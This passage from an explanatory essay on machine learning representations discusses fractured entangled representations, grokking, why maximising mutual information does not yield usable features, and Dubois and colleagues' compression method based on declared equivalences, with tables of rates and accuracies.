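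The evolved network's neurons show symmetric patterns from the early layers on, and separate neurons correspond to the shape of the skull, the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, the neurons show irregular patches, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network represents one concept in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means unrelated concepts interfere with each other.

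They suspect that large models have the same fault. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the total for chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. This is thin evidence about its internals. They acknowledge that such signs fade in newer models, and they describe the picture networks as a toy domain. Their evidence is also weaker because the skull came from the evolved network, so a neat way of drawing it was certain to exist.

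In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent can reach partly organised networks, but only with a suitable depth and pattern of connections. They repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest, which in one case cut 5,477 weights to 343. They then altered each remaining weight and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on every picture with equally small networks. The new method scored above zero and did better with better optimisers, but its scores fell when a few layers were added to or removed from the best depth.

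*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with vision-language models instead of people choosing the pictures. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one gradient descent had produced, and small changes to its weights mostly left a recognisable skull. But its neurons did not correspond neatly to features such as eyes or a mouth.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective instead. A second network, a small autoencoder, compresses each neuron's activations over all the inputs and rebuilds them. For a picture of a butterfly, it compresses one neuron's 65,536 activations into two numbers. The main network minimises its ordinary error plus the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which pushes it to compute regular patterns. Rescaling every neuron's activations to the same variance stops the network from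 lowering the reconstruction error by shrinking them. The autoencoder learns only from the activations it already rebuilds best, because otherwise it would adapt to the irregular ones and no longer push the main network towards regular patterns.

Networks trained this way produced nearly the same butterfly with visibly more regular neurons. Sheppard and colleagues then tested a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on division modulo 97. Such networks often fit the training examples early but solve unseen ones only much later, a delay called grokking. An ordinary run fitted its examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to generalise. With the new penalty, the median network needed about 12 times fewer steps than with weight decay alone. That count excludes the steps needed to train the autoencoder, and the task is very small.

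Compressing the activations does help in this experiment, but the ELBO has no term for that. Two networks that produce the same picture have the same code length for that picture.

### More information is not enough

If code length does not determine which representation to use, choosing the one with the most information about the data may not be enough either, because a representation can hold all the information in a form that is hard to use. Suppose a data point consists of two fair coin tosses, and a later task is to recover the first. One representation stores both tosses. Another stores the second toss and whether the two agree. Both hold 2 bits, and either can be computed from the other. A linear rule can always recover the first toss from the first representation, but any linear rule applied to the second is right in at most three of the four cases.

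Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested this with real networks in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. Several successful self-supervised methods train encoders to maximise an estimate of the mutual information between two views of an image. Here the views were the top and bottom halves of MNIST digits. One estimate, InfoNCE, uses a scoring function called the critic, which has to pick the bottom half that belongs to a given top half from a batch of 128. The better the critic does, the higher the estimate, which is a lower bound on the mutual information. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half classified about 85 per cent of the digits correctly.

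"On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning" first tests invertible encoders, which keep the true mutual information between the image and the encoder's output constant whatever their weights. Training still raised both the estimated mutual information and the accuracy of a linear classifier on the encoder's output. Training the same kind of encoder to make linear classification as hard as possible lowered accuracy below that of raw pixels. All of these encoders have the same, maximal mutual information. Similarly, a PNG file preserves the whole image, but a linear classifier would probably do badly on its bits.

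Better estimates didn't help either. A more powerful critic can give a tighter bound, but the representations learned with one barely beat raw pixels, while those learned with a simple critic and a looser bound did clearly better. Tschannen and colleagues also trained convolutional and fully connected encoders to the same value of the bound. The convolutional encoders gave more accurate classifiers, although both kinds reached about 94 per cent accuracy when trained directly on the labels.

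Metric learning provides a different explanation for the success of these methods. The matching game pulls the representations of matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. With a simple critic, the InfoNCE objective is the same, up to constants, as an established loss for learning distances. On this account, the choice of matching pairs matters more than the estimate of mutual information, because that choice determines which differences the network learns to ignore.

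### Saying which differences do not matter

In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) turn that choice into an exact criterion. The designer declares some items equivalent, such as an image and a slightly rotated copy of it. The tasks of interest are all those that have the same answer for equivalent items. A function M(x) is called a maximal invariant if it gives two items the same value exactly when they are equivalent. For example, if points are equivalent when one can be rotated onto the other around a fixed centre, a point's distance from that centre is a maximal invariant.

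Every task of interest can be solved from M(x) as well as from x, and naming M(x) is itself the hardest such task. Dubois and colleagues prove that a representation which loses at most δ bits of predictive accuracy on any of the tasks needs a rate of at least

H[M(X)] − δ,

as long as δ is below H[M(X)], and that this rate is achievable. With no loss allowed, the rate is the entropy of M. For 1,000 fair coin tosses whose order doesn't matter, M is the number of heads. Sending that number takes about 6 bits, against 1,000 for the full sequence.

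In the example with the letters a, b and c, suppose no later task distinguishes a from c. Then M is whether the letter is b, and its entropy is 1 bit. The table compares four latents that all allow the shortest code for the letters, 1.5 bits.

| Latent | Rate | Largest loss on any task of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Fair coin with two letters per side | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whether the letter is b | 1 | 0 |
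| The letter itself | 1.5 | 0 |

Only the third representation reaches zero loss at the lowest possible rate, so stating that a and c are equivalent is enough to identify it. If the tasks had to distinguish a from c, the same criterion would select the letter itself.

Dubois and colleagues built two kinds of compressor on this principle. One encodes a distorted image and learns to reconstruct the undistorted original. On handwritten digits that they had rotated, shifted and stretched, it needed 48 bits per image, compared with 130 for an ordinary neural compressor, without making the digits harder to classify. The other is trained on the matching game, with an added penalty on the rate. On a set of small photographs called STL10, it took 121 times less space than PNG with no loss of classification accuracy. Although the two objectives have the same theoretical optimum, the reconstructing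 version lost at least 16 percentage points of accuracy on STL10, which Dubois and colleagues attribute to their choice of encoder network.

The choice of equivalence largely determines the rate. With three increasingly drastic sets of distortions of digit images, the first compressor needed 185.3, 79.0 and 5.7 bits. In the last case, all images of the same digit counted as equivalent, so the ideal rate was the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten digits.

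Their largest experiment started from CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions. In effect, CLIP treats an image and its caption as equivalent. They froze CLIP, trained a small compressor on its output, and used the same compressor on eight datasets it had not been trained on. The table shows four.

| Dataset | JPEG, bits per image | Compressed CLIP output, bits per image | Accuracy from the compressed output | Accuracy of a supervised model on the original images |
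|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,490,000 | 1,350 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Cars | 192,000 | 1,470 | 79.6% | 49.1% |
| PCam (tissue samples) | 96,000 | 1,490 | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,500 | 1,410 | 95.2% | 96.7% |

JPEG is an easy baseline to beat because its designers wanted to preserve what people see, and the reported sizes leave out the CLIP network. The lead on Cars comes from CLIP, which scored 80.8 per cent on that dataset before compression. Still, about a thousandth of the bits in an ImageNet file were enough to classify the image as accurately as a strong model given the whole file.

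Which equivalence worked better depended on the task. Dubois and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, one trained to match images with captions and the other to match differently cropped and altered copies of an image. On Cars, the caption network reached 68.0 per cent accuracy and the other 29.6. On CIFAR-10, the caption network reached 65.5 per cent and the other 78.6.

The method also permanently discards information. Someone who keeps only what a caption would mention may later be unable to mark the outline of each object in the image, so Dubois and colleagues suggest keeping an original copy. The theorem concerns the best possible predictor, not a linear one, so it doesn't guarantee that the answer will be easy to extract. Finally, the method requires transformations that remove a lot of detail without changing the answers, and these may be hard to find for some tasks.
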